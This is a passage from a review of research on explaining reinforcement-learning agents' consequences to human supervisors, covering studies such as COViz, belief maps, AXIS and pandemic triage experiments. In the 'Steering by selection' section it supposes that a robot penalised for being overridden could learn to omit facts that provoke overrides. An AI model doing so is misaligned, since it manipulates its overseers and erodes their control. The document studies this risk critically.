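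(The example follows the paper's stated aim for the bonus. The formula printed there subtracts the two rewards in the opposite order, which would penalise the user's action wherever the agent's own action pays better. This is presumably a slip.)

### What people preferred

The 2018 paper also reports a pilot survey in which van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for their grid world and asked which one helped them more to understand the agent. The examples differed in whether they covered only the next action or the whole policy, and in whether they gave only the contrast with the second-best option or listed every consequence. Participants then said which properties had guided their choices. They tended to favour explanations that covered the policy and gave plenty of information. The researchers add that explanations of a single action may have seemed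 trivial, because the best next move was usually obvious from the map.

The survey measured what people liked to read about a small puzzle with no time limit, not whether they understood the agent any better. A supervisor managing a fire might well prefer one sentence about the next action. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings reveal users' opinions but not whether an explanation works. They would rather test whether people can predict the agent's next action or goal, or measure how well a human-agent team performs. Predicting the next action is a poor test of many consequential explanations, though, because an explanation like "I will mostly move up" already contains the answer. A fair test would use a situation that the explanation did not cover.

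### Two outcomes side by side

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes a test of a program called COViz with agents that drove a car on a simulated motorway. At a chosen moment, COViz makes the agent take its second-best action once, then lets it follow its own policy for several more steps. The user sees a video of both futures, in which a red rectangle marks the car that took the second-best action as it drifts away from the real one.

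The researchers trained three agents with different preferences for speed, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. Participants saw four scenes per agent and judged which of two things it prioritized. The explanations were videos, bars that split the Q-value into the parts due to each kind of reward, or both. In the first study, each of 115 people (after exclusions) saw one type of explanation. In the second, each of 49 people saw every type. The table gives the share of correct answers.

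| What participants saw | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes without explanation | 0.31 | not tested |
| Videos of both outcomes | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Videos and bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Combining the videos and bars worked better than using either alone in both studies, and the two did not differ significantly from each other. This fits the distinction between consequences and reasons. A video of a car moving into the right-hand lane doesn't show whether the agent favors changing lanes or being on the right. The bars show this, but not what would have happened otherwise. It is less clear how well the videos worked alone, because the paper describes scores of 0.42 and 0.45 as better than random, but the sample question offers two answers, so guessing would score 0.5.

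People tended to favor what helped them less. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the videos first and 26 ranked the combination last, although it had helped them most. In the first study, the group without any explanation had the highest average satisfaction and the lowest accuracy, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant. These results are a good reason not to rely much on the 2018 survey.

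COViz changes only one action, so it has the same problem as the invented grid with *σ* = 1. When Amitai and colleagues first picked scenes by how much the agent preferred its best action, the car returned to its original course after the changed action, and the two videos looked almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead, which is roughly what the foil policy does.

### When contrasts help

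Van der Waa's method and COViz are both based on the idea that people understand an agent better when they can compare its choice with an alternative. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) found little support for this. Participants memorised how a player called Alice moves through a maze, then predicted another player's moves using a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer. Some branches of the contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice", while every branch of the complete tree ended in a move.

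People answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when the complete tree was the smaller one. They also found the complete tree easier when it was small. The contrastive tree was never significantly better, even when it was much shorter, and accuracy did not differ significantly. The researchers excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the result describes people who could read such charts fairly well. The study also tested contrasts between actions, not consequences. Participants had to remember Alice's rule, whereas a supervisor who reads the results of both extinguishing and evacuating can see both sides of the comparison.

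Later studies are more favourable. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave an agent feedback and then judged whether its updated policy was an improvement. Those who saw scenes in which the old and new policies differed most judged best overall, but for the scene on which they had given feedback, a replay worked better. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studies agents that programmers build from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Contrastive explanations of these agents were significantly shorter, and people reported more trust and better understanding. These are again self-reports, and more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. The paper also warns that the foil has to match what the user expected.

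*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that explaining why a task had failed and which tasks could come next helped people predict the behaviour of teams of learning agents better than a baseline method did. The paper attributes this improvement to separating certain features from uncertain ones. That supports telling people how certain a forecast is, which the 2018 templates don't do.

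Sometimes a user already knows what the foil would lead to, as when she asks why a robot didn't fetch the milk. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, therefore trained two models alongside their agent. The forward model predicts what an action would lead to. The reverse model works back from the result the user wanted and generates a picture of how the world would have had to look for the agent to choose her action. In this report's terms, that picture is a counterfactual explanation, though the researchers produced it with the same kind of model as a forecast.

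In a test of this method, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee properly because somebody had moved, blocked or removed an object. Each person had to find the cause among 16 possible combinations of object and event. Those who saw the generated pictures were right 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 26.5 per cent for those who saw only the video and snapshots. Both groups took about the same time, but those who saw the generated pictures reported a lower workload and more trust. More trust is a doubtful benefit, since the agent had performed badly in all four scenarios. The study had no group that saw forecasts from the forward model, so it doesn't show which of the two kinds of explanation helps more.

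### Accurate forecasts and faithful ones

A report of consequences can be inaccurate, meaning that events turn out differently, or unfaithful, meaning that the agent did not act on the forecast it reported. Either failure can occur without the other, as in these invented cases from the burning office.

| | The robot acted on the forecast | The robot acted on something else |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | The robot extinguishes first because the fire would spread, and it would have. | The fire would have spread, but the robot extinguishes first because of a fixed rule. |
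| The forecast is wrong | The robot extinguishes first because it expects the roof to hold, and the roof gives way. | A separate program wrongly predicts that the roof will hold, and the robot never considered the roof. |

The example of the robot rewarded for quick rescues showed that an accurate forecast is enough to judge one decision but not to predict the next. A faithful forecast can be valuable even when it is wrong, because a supervisor who knows the building may notice the robot's mistake about the roof and override the robot in time.

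A blackjack experiment illustrates the difference. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) trained one agent properly and another on a small, fixed store of past games. The second agent overestimated its chances of going bust if it took another card, so it stopped too early. A forward simulation of its play, like the one in the 2018 method, draws cards with the true odds, so it shows what will happen if the agent takes a card but not the overestimate that explains why it usually doesn't.

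An agent has particular trouble accurately predicting the consequences of an option it rejects. It learns most about the situations it often visits, and it rarely visits those that follow from actions it avoids. Singh and colleagues note that their models may predict poorly when a counterfactual is far from the agent's usual experience, and that learned models tend to lose information about parts of the world that don't matter to the policy. A robot may therefore compare a good forecast of its own plan with a poor forecast of the supervisor's alternative, and she couldn't tell unless it reported how sure it was of each.

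Baier and colleagues list two further unsolved problems. An action can have side effects that the agent's model leaves out. The agent may also change its plan after making the forecast, so a correct report can become wrong minutes later.

An agent can sometimes work out the consequences of an action more easily after the event than before it. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with models that start from what actually happened and predict only what a different action would have changed, with luck held constant. These models were easier to learn than ordinary ones in settings where the surroundings are harder to predict than the effects of an action. The paper used them to improve training, but the same approach could help a fire brigade review whether evacuating first would have been better, given how the smoke spread. It can't help a supervisor who has to decide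 beforehand, because it relies on knowing what happened.

### Recording what the agent expects

To get a faithful forecast, Yau and colleagues record one while the agent learns. In Q-learning, a common training method, the agent corrects its estimate after each step:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *λQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is the best action there, and *α* sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. Alongside the Q-values, the program keeps a "belief map", *H*, of the states and actions the agent expects to go through. It updates the map by the same rule, with a count of one visit, **1**, in place of the reward:

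*H*(*s*, *a*) ← *H*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[**1** + *λH*(*s*′, *a*′) − *H*(*s*, *a*)].

If both tables start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and adding the results always gives the Q-value, so the map breaks down the same number the agent acts on. In the invented grid, the map for moving up would show three clear tiles, one forest tile and the goal, whose rewards again add up to 8.4.

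The paper also offers a proof that nobody can in general reconstruct such a record from the values afterwards. In the invented grid, for example, the agent could move up once, then turn right and go up the middle column instead of the left one. That route also has three clear tiles and one forest tile, so it is also worth 8.4. Someone who knows only that moving up is worth 8.4 cannot tell which forest tile the agent expects to cross. The published proof uses a smaller case, with two routes that are both worth 2.

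The proof is correct, but it is narrower than the paper's claim that after-the-fact explanations of this kind are impossible. It applies when several policies are equally good and the investigator has only the values. An investigator who can run the agent in a simulator will see which route it takes, but not what it had learned to expect, which was the important part in the blackjack case.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something that at first seems to contradict this. If an agent can pursue many different goals on request, its choices reveal what it has learned about the world. An investigator offers it either-or goals, notes which one it goes for, and infers which it treats as more likely to succeed. From enough of these choices she can estimate the true probability *P* that an action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

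√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))],

where *n* is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and *δ* is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a proportion. There is no contradiction, because this method uses choices across many goals, while Yau's proof concerns values learned for one task.

The formula matters most for rare dangers. Suppose *n* is 101 and *δ* is 0.1. If falling iron has a 50% chance of blocking the exit, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points. If the chance is 2%, the error can be about as large as the chance itself, so a competent agent may never have learned that the danger exists. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate results. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole situation and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability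 and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, but its estimates are worse for agents that randomise.

A more modest approach is to change one detail of a situation and see how the agent's estimate of future reward changes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, using an agent trained on Crafter, a simple Minecraft-style game in which players need an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. In 95.6 per cent of test situations, the agent valued having both the diamond and the pickaxe above having either one alone or neither, so it had learned more than that diamonds are good. The test shows that the agent takes a consequence into account, but not what sequence of events it expects. Researchers can also test only for the consequences they think to check.

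The belief map's guarantee holds for agents that store their values in a table, but not for neural networks, which start from random numbers. The map has to run from the beginning of training, so it can't be used on an agent that is already trained, such as a robot a fire brigade has bought. Yau and colleagues did not test it on users either.

They also call the map's contents "intended outcomes", which is too strong, since it includes everything the agent expects, wanted or not. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a stricter definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good once it was guaranteed to bring about that outcome too. In the invented grid, guaranteeing that the other route also led through a forest would not make that route more attractive, so the agent expects the forest without intending it.

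### Letting a language model run the tests

The methods so far need someone to supply the alternative, or they use the agent's second choice. In AXIS, the driving system of Gyevnár and colleagues, a language model decides what to test. Its four commands let it add a vehicle, remove one, make one behave differently, or query what one was doing at a given time. After each simulation, the model reads the result and writes a provisional explanation, for up to ten rounds. The tests help with faithfulness, as in the lane-change example, but the language model still writes the final explanation and may misread the results.

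The researchers tested five language models on ten traffic scenarios. Another language model scored the explanations, so there are no results from human users. All five models scored higher for correctness with AXIS than when they explained the scene without a simulator. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4.1 rose from 3.00 to 3.23, for example, and o4-mini from 3.59 to 4.23. When the judge had to predict the car's next action from the explanation, its accuracy rose for two models and fell for three. The comparison also favors AXIS because, for each question, the researchers used its explanation from the round the judge had scored highest for preference and correctness together, while the models without a simulator had no such choice of rounds.

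AXIS did worst when a vehicle was hidden from view or a driver behaved irrationally. The language models treated everyone on the road as rule-abiding, so they never tested what would happen if someone broke the rules. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may be better at this. But a simulator only produces results for the scenarios a model runs. In the burning office, a model could compare every order of tasks and still miss the falling iron if it never simulated the roof giving way.

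## The argument that knowing consequences gives people control

Even if a robot correctly predicts that iron will block the exit, telling the supervisor is useful only if it gives her more control over what happens. Verhagen and colleagues think that it does, and recommend that agents explain potential consequences when they decide who will make a moral decision. Their reasoning, together with the assumptions it needs, comes to four premises:

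1. A person controls an outcome, and answers for it, only if she could have foreseen it.
2. In a human-agent team, the agent often knows the likely outcomes better than the person does.
3. An agent that states those outcomes gives the person the foresight she lacked.
4. A person who foresees harm and can step in will do so when it matters.

If all four claims are true, consequential explanations give people more control and make it fairer to hold them responsible. The third and fourth claims are the weakest.

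### Foreseeing an outcome and answering for it

The first premise comes from moral philosophy. Philosophers usually say that a person must meet two conditions to be morally responsible for an action, meaning open to praise or blame for it. She must have acted freely enough (the control condition) and known enough about what she was doing (the epistemic condition, or knowledge condition). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it. She falls and breaks an arm. Whether John is to blame seems to depend on whether he was aware of what he was doing (he may have taken the button for a light switch), its moral significance, its consequences and his alternatives.

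Philosophers disagree about how much John has to foresee. Some think he must have believed that Mary might break her arm, while others think it is enough that he believed somebody might get hurt. Philosophers usually require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, he may be to blame for not knowing what the button did, and therefore for the injury. Similarly, a supervisor who habitually ignores the robot's warnings can't plead that she didn't know.

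But foreseeing more harm may not make a person more blameworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Zimmerman thinks that foreseen consequences increase the number of things a person is to blame for, but not how much blame she deserves. If he is right, a robot that lists six possible harms instead of two makes the supervisor answerable for more things without making her deserve more blame.

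A more serious challenge comes from agents that act continuously. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the leader of a research group whose software agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent declines each meeting for a sensible reason, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students she is meant to supervise. She could not have foreseen each refusal, and approving them one by one would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues still hold her answerable, though she may not deserve blame. She has to justify the rules she gave the agent and show that she reviewed the results often enough. On this view, the first premise is false if it is about single actions.

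A defender of the argument can reply that the forecast should then be about the rule. The group leader could have foreseen the problem if the agent had told her that declining short-notice requests would mostly turn away students. Baum, Kiener and colleagues similarly suggest testing draft rules on a simulated agent before using them. Zhang's robot does this on a small scale when it shows a team leader which victim her ranking would select. The first premise therefore still holds, but for a busy software agent the useful forecasts are about instructions and patterns. The supervisor of the burning office faces a few separate decisions, so a forecast for each makes more sense there.

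### What the agent knows better

The robot is in the room with the sensors, so the second premise is probably true of smoke and temperature. It is less likely to be true of the outcome of the option the robot rejects, because learning agents often predict such outcomes poorly. The supervisor also knows things the robot doesn't, for example that builders weakened the roof last year.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a decision in which neither the system nor the person knows enough alone. The system recommends the best option given its data. The person knows another fact that, combined with those data, shows the recommendation is terrible, but she can't work this out without knowing what the system relied on. In the burning office, a supervisor who hears only "the roof will hold for ten minutes" can't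 tell whether the robot has allowed for the building work. An agent should therefore give the main assumptions behind its forecast.

The accuracy of a forecast also matters for responsibility. Philosophers tend to treat foresight of consequences as true belief, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*. By that standard, a supervisor who believes a wrong forecast has not foreseen what happens, even if she read it carefully.

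### Herbert and April

Verhagen and colleagues think potential consequences probably meet the epistemic condition better than feature attributions do, especially for the probable results of an action and its moral significance. When the agent covers both options, the person also learns about her alternatives. Of the four things John had to be aware of, this leaves only what he was doing, which is the subject of the objection by Baum, Mantel and colleagues.

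Their example is Herbert, a human resources manager who uses a recommendation system to choose between job applicants. The system is biased against Black women, so it recommends rejecting April. A trustworthy organisation has accredited the system, so Herbert reasonably believes it has no such bias and follows the recommendation. He knows he is rejecting April, but he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. He is therefore not responsible for the discrimination, and possibly nobody is. If the system had told him that it relied on her university, her hobbies and her postcode, he could at least have become suspicious.

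A forecast would not have helped him, because April loses the job to somebody else whether the system marked her down for lack of experience or for her race. The problem is the reason for the decision, which a list of outcomes doesn't include. A robot rescuing people from a fire could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it finds two equally injured people and takes the man out first because of a bias in its training. It correctly predicts that both will be outside within four minutes, so the supervisor sees nothing to object to.

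In a second version of the example, Herbert ranks April among his top three applicants, but the system does not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected something he missed, for example that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. He can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary either way. Baum, Mantel and colleagues conclude that he needs to know the system's reasons and how much weight each one has. They argue that without this information, the system is pointless when it agrees with him and leaves him unable to decide responsibly when it disagrees.

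A defender of consequential explanations has a good answer to this second version, because the reason that Herbert missed is itself a forecast. He would learn what he had overlooked if someone told him, "If you hire April, she will probably leave within a year," and he could check that against what he knows about her. In many practical disagreements, the two sides want the same outcome but make different forecasts. The supervisor and the robot, for example, presumably both want the victim to get out alive but disagree about the roof.

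Explanations by reasons are incomplete too, because they leave out unwanted side effects such as the blocked exit. Baum, Mantel and colleagues themselves say that a responsible person must be in a position to know, among other things, an action's probable consequences. They concede that a neural network may contain no reasoning process in the relevant sense. In that case, they would build a simpler model that behaves like the system in similar cases and take the reasons from that. Such a model may be unfaithful to the original, just as a forecast from a separate simulator may be.

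None of this answers the first version. Overall figures can look normal even when a system is biased, as Baum, Mantel and colleagues point out, so a defender can't assume that discrimination would show up over hundreds of decisions as too many rejected Black women. And April would have been wronged even if she were the only one. The third premise therefore holds for harmful results, but where the grounds of a decision may be wrong, the person also needs the agent's reasons.

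### Foresight without the power to act

The fourth premise assumes that the person can step in, which often depends on time. Baum, Mantel and colleagues accept that some decisions leave too little time for a person to take over, let alone read an explanation first. If self-driving cars prove much safer than human drivers, it may be better to let the cars act alone, even if nobody is then directly responsible for a particular crash. The authors refuse to extend this to autonomous weapons because they think the stakes are too high. In firefighting, only some decisions can wait several minutes.

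People can also be in charge without having much choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, they saw six actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. On the last flight, the drone crashed whatever they did.

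Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in any other group, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash. People with two, four or six actions felt about equally responsible. But the group with one action was also the only one that made significantly better decisions, so the restriction improved safety only where it left no real choice. These participants could still reject the one action, but hardly any did, and across all groups people rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call the option to reject a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing could not have saved the drone.

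The study gave nobody a forecast, and it measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. Still, a forecast could make such a position worse. Suppose the supervisor reads that the exit will probably be blocked, but the robot starts before she can reach the override button. If the victim dies, the log will contain the warning she received. She meets the knowledge condition but not the control condition, so the forecast has mainly made her easier to blame. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers without real influence can end up as scapegoats.

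The defender can reply that forecasts were never meant to replace the power to act. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes that overseers under the European Union's AI Act should have the necessary skills, training and authority, although people disagree about what this requires. In the burning office it would at least require a working override and enough time between the robot's announcement and its action. The fire brigade would also have to support a supervisor whose reasonable override turned out badly.

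People who can step in may not do so. Participants in the 2025 firefighting experiment took back only about 27 per cent of the more sensitive decisions that the more autonomous robot had kept. Experiments are needed to show whether a forecast makes people do so more often, because the premise alone cannot settle this.

### Steering by selection

An agent that reports consequences has to leave most of them out, and what it leaves out can change the person's decision. Suppose the robot tells the supervisor, "If I evacuate first, the fire may reach the corridor. If I extinguish first, the victim will wait three minutes longer." Both statements are true, and she will probably let it extinguish the fire first. If it had mentioned the iron instead of the three minutes, she might have overridden it. Even if nobody designed the robot to do this, it could learn to omit whatever tends to provoke an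 override if its training penalised it each time a person overrode it.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), a field study of 62 American military cadets, suggests that people's moral decisions change easily. For three months, 41 of the cadets worked with a humanoid robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then had to choose between five options in an imaginary war. The options ranged from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths) to saving all the soldiers and losing all the civilians (about 4 million deaths).

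After the cadets made their first choice, their adviser told them in writing to minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The adviser then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 ended up with their original answer. The robot and human advisers were about equally influential. The options already stated who would die, so neither piece of advice added facts, and the cadets were responding to which outcome the adviser singled out.

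This is only indirect evidence about consequential explanations, because the advisers made recommendations rather than forecasts. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, and some cadets may have changed their answers because they thought they were supposed to. One wrote of adjusting the answer to follow the adviser's "request". But the study shows that an adviser can shift people's answers in both directions without deceiving them. An agent that also controls which facts people see could presumably shift their answers further.

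One remedy is for the agent to report the same kinds of outcome, good and bad, for every option, as in the 2025 firefighting experiment. Tossell and colleagues likewise recommend showing competing values side by side. But somebody still has to decide what to include. Explanations that give reasons have the same problem. Baum, Mantel and colleagues would have a system give only its most relevant reasons at first, because too much information distracts people. Omitted consequences may be harder to detect afterwards than omitted reasons, since nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to.

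### Outcomes, duties and fairness

Verhagen and colleagues expected that explaining potential consequences would best support moral awareness because it "closely aligns with utilitarianism", the view that the right action is the one with the best overall results for everyone. People who reject utilitarianism will see this as a bias. A fire officer may think she has to go back for a victim because she promised to, or that it is unfair if older people always wait longest. If the robot tells her only the gains and losses, she may start to decide by adding them up.

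The firefighting experiment doesn't show whether this happens. The researchers measured participants' utilitarian leanings beforehand, but only to make the groups comparable. They then reported how often people overrode the robots, but not whether the decisions became more utilitarian.

The cadets' written explanations are somewhat reassuring. Their five options differed only in how many soldiers and civilians would die, and Tossell and colleagues acknowledge that this design assumed a consequentialist model of moral judgment, which compares options only by their outcomes. Many cadets appealed to duties anyway. After the second piece of advice, 57 per cent mentioned a duty to protect civilians, up from 33 per cent after the first. Some argued that soldiers had "signed up to fight" and civilians had not. One rejected the option with the fewest deaths because all the dead would be civilians.

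People can evidently think of duties when an agent lists only outcomes, but the cadets could do so because the options listed who would die. If they had seen only the total number of deaths, they could not have applied a duty to civilians. A robot should therefore say that "two firefighters will have to enter the room" and not just give a probability of injury.

Better wording can't help when fair and unfair decisions have the same outcome, as in Herbert's case. In such cases, the fire brigade could borrow an idea from Baum, Kiener and colleagues and set limits in advance. For example, it could forbid the robot to choose between victims by gender, which Zhang's robot would do if the team leader ranked gender first. The robot would then report consequences only for the options the rules allow. But somebody would still need to know the robot's reasons to check that it was following the rules.

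## Delayed effects: the triage interviews and the rescue experiment

A fire brigade that limits its robot's choices before a fire exercises what *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) calls prior control. People make the moral decisions before the problem arises, which gives them more time to think. Under real-time control, they make these decisions as the problem arises, so they know more about the circumstances. Another drawback of prior control is that its effects come late. A team leader who tells a robot to rescue younger victims first may realise what she has asked for only when it passes a badly injured old man. A study in which health professionals exercised both kinds of control proposed that an agent should explain the consequences of a person's own instructions.

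### Three ways to share a triage

In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues asked seven health professionals to do triage in a simulated pandemic, which meant sending each patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. Four of them had done triage as volunteers, and three worked in hospitals. Beds were scarce, and patients got worse while they waited. Each professional first handled 16 patients alone and then worked with an agent under three designs, always in the same order. (One missed the shared design because of a technical problem.)

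| Design | Who decides | What the professional can do | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The professional | Follow the agent's advice or ignore it | Confidence, feature attribution, contrast |
| Shared triage | The agent takes the clear cases and leaves the moral dilemmas to the professional | Change who handles a patient | Contrast for the division of patients, feature attribution for the agent's decisions |
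| Autonomous agent | The agent | Watch and ask for explanations | Feature attribution |

A confidence explanation states how sure the agent is of its advice. The advising agent also showed each patient's estimated chance of survival under each kind of care, but the researchers did not present these figures as an explanation.

In the shared and autonomous designs, the agent followed values that the professional had stated in a questionnaire. The questions covered whether age, profession, gender and family situation should affect a patient's priority, and in which direction. The agent gave a patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. For each stated preference, it added 0.25 if the patient fitted it and subtracted 0.25 if not. Patients with at least 2.5 points were meant for intensive care, and other patients with at least 1.5 were meant for the ward.

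Suppose a professional gives priority to people under 60, medical staff and people with children. A 40-year-old nurse with children and average symptoms scores 2 + 0.75 = 2.75, enough for intensive care. A childless, retired 70-year-old teacher with severe symptoms scores 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 and goes to the ward. The professional may have meant her answers only to break ties between equally ill patients, but together they outweigh the difference in severity. She could easily miss this when filling in the questionnaire, and an agent could warn her by showing her these two patients.

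### What the professionals used and what they ignored

The professionals felt most in control when the agent only gave advice. Five of the seven ranked that design first, and six liked the autonomous agent least. On average, they rated their feeling of responsibility for the patients' well-being at 4.58 out of 5 with the advising agent and 4.16 in shared triage, and they felt least responsible when the agent worked alone. None of them felt that the questionnaire gave them control, though some noticed that the agent was following their answers.

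The professionals liked that shared triage was faster, but most found it hard to keep an overview. Whenever the agent assigned an intensive care bed, the professional working with it had one fewer for her own patients. Several therefore tried to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, which removed much of the benefit of sharing the work.

The participants hardly used the explanations in any of the designs. One said that with the autonomous agent, reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. But afterwards they all said explanations were useful.

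Another reason people didn't read the explanations was that they trusted the agent. Many of the professionals changed their minds when the agent's advice differed from their own view, because they thought it reflected what doctors generally decide. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. But the agent had learned from ten non-experts who had made their choices without any shortage of beds. An explanation can't correct this overtrust if people trust the agent too much to read it.

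The survival figures were an exception. The professionals said the figures helped them cope with the time pressure, and five of them missed having them in shared triage. The professionals also regarded the figures as an explanation of the agent's reasoning. The figures forecast the outcome of each option, so the information the professionals valued most was in effect a consequential explanation. The figures were also much shorter than the other explanations, so they may have been popular as much for their format as for their content.

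### The delayed-effects hypothesis

Van der Waa and colleagues concluded that people feel more in control when they see the effects of their control sooner. When a professional took a patient back from the agent, she saw the change at once, whereas her answers to the questionnaire took effect only later. They proposed that when effects are delayed, the agent should explain the consequences of the person's control. For example, it could simulate how it would behave if she gave a particular instruction. They hoped this would make people feel more in control and help them judge whether an instruction would do what they intended.

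Laboratory research gives some support to the idea about delay. *The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome* reports that people became less likely to say "it was me" as the delay after a movement grew from 100 to 600 milliseconds. In *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning*, people rated the link between a cause and its effect as weaker when the effect came two or five seconds later than when it was immediate. However, delays of this length make people unsure what caused an event, whereas the professionals knew they had filled in a questionnaire and that the agent was using it. Their lack of felt control may therefore have had a different cause.

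The most obvious alternative explanation is that the professionals could not intervene. Besides the delay, the autonomous agent differed from the others in that it made every decision, worked quickly and could not be overruled. The professionals complained about being unable to overrule it, and the only one who favoured this design did so on the condition that people could overrule it. In shared triage, the agent relied on the same questionnaire with a similar delay, yet the professionals felt some control because they could take patients back. This suggests that being able to override the agent mattered more than the delay.

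Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, review experiments in which both longer delays and more automation weakened people's feeling of control. In one of these, by Berberian and colleagues, people in a flight simulator felt less in control the more the automation did. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* calls this a pioneering demonstration of the effect. The triage interviews can't separate the two influences, because the design with the most automation was also the one that gave the professionals only delayed control. That design also always came last, when they may have been tired.

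Helping people judge their instructions is the more important of the two benefits that van der Waa and colleagues hoped for, because people can feel in control when they aren't. Pagliari and colleagues describe a game in which players moved a dot that responded to their commands with a delay. Players felt more in control when a computer ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out all of them. The computer was obeying them less, but they performed better and apparently took this as a sign of control. An explanation could likewise reassure a supervisor without giving her any more influence over the robot.

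### Three measures of control

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, used the same kind of triage task to test ways of measuring control. Their 21 participants had no medical background. Everyone first worked alone and then used the three designs in random order, which removed one weakness of the interviews. The researchers measured three kinds of control:

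- **Subjective control** is how much control people feel they have. Participants rated four statements and said how content they were with a sample of the decisions.
- **Normative control** is the ability to make the team follow external rules. An experienced ambulance nurse had judged which decisions complied with the triage guidelines, and the researchers counted how many did.
- **Moral control** is the ability to make the team follow one's own values. The researchers compared the decisions with the values participants had stated in a questionnaire.

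Subjective control did not differ significantly between the designs, which seems to contradict the interviews. However, none of the four statements mentions control; they cover keeping an overview, time pressure, and whether the decisions were appropriate and distributed care well. As van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge, someone may approve of how an agent distributed care without having any control over it.

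The results on responsibility fit the interviews better. Participants reported a lower moral load when the agent decided alone than in any other condition. The researchers measured moral load with four statements, including one about feeling responsible for the patients. So there is fairly good evidence that people feel less morally involved when their only control is an instruction given in advance, but less evidence that they feel less in control.

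The clearest differences were in normative control. Participants followed the guidelines most often in shared triage and next most often with an advising agent. The autonomous agent did not do significantly better than participants working alone. Across all conditions, only 54 per cent of decisions followed the guidelines, partly because there were too few beds for everyone who qualified.

Van den Bosch and colleagues think that participants learned to look ahead. For example, a participant might send a severely ill but fit patient to the ward, against the guidelines, to keep the last intensive care bed for somebody worse. The study could not confirm this, and the nurse had judged each patient without knowing how many beds were left. If they are right, this shows a drawback of prior control, because the autonomous agent applied its scoring rule to whoever was waiting and could not change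 its plan as a person might. A useful consequential explanation would then cover the whole shift. For instance, the agent could warn that under the current instructions, intensive care would probably be full after the sixth patient.

The measure of moral control failed. On a scale from −1 to 1, average scores were close to zero in every condition, which would suggest that participants' values had no influence on the decisions. But the autonomous agent used those values to calculate its decisions, and its score was still −0.14. The researchers attribute this to the questionnaire, which asked abstract questions such as whether younger people should have priority. They would prefer to infer people's values from their decisions in concrete cases. This is another argument for showing people the consequences of their instructions, because someone who objects to a particular result may realize that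 her instructions did not express what she wanted.

### How a firefighter chose the explanation

Zhang tested the proposal of van der Waa and colleagues in a 2022 master's thesis, using the simulated rescue in which a team leader ranks the characteristics of victims. To decide what the robot should tell the leader, Zhang asked a part-time firefighter to rank five explanations on seven questions. One was purely consequential and one purely counterfactual. The other three each combined a consequential explanation with a contrastive explanation, a feature attribution or a counterfactual.

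The firefighter ranked the combination with a counterfactual first for giving new information, giving reasons, helping him predict the robot, and making him feel in control. He ranked it last for ease of understanding. He found the consequential explanation alone the easiest to understand and the closest to what he had expected. He preferred the combination with a contrast for showing that the robot had understood his values.

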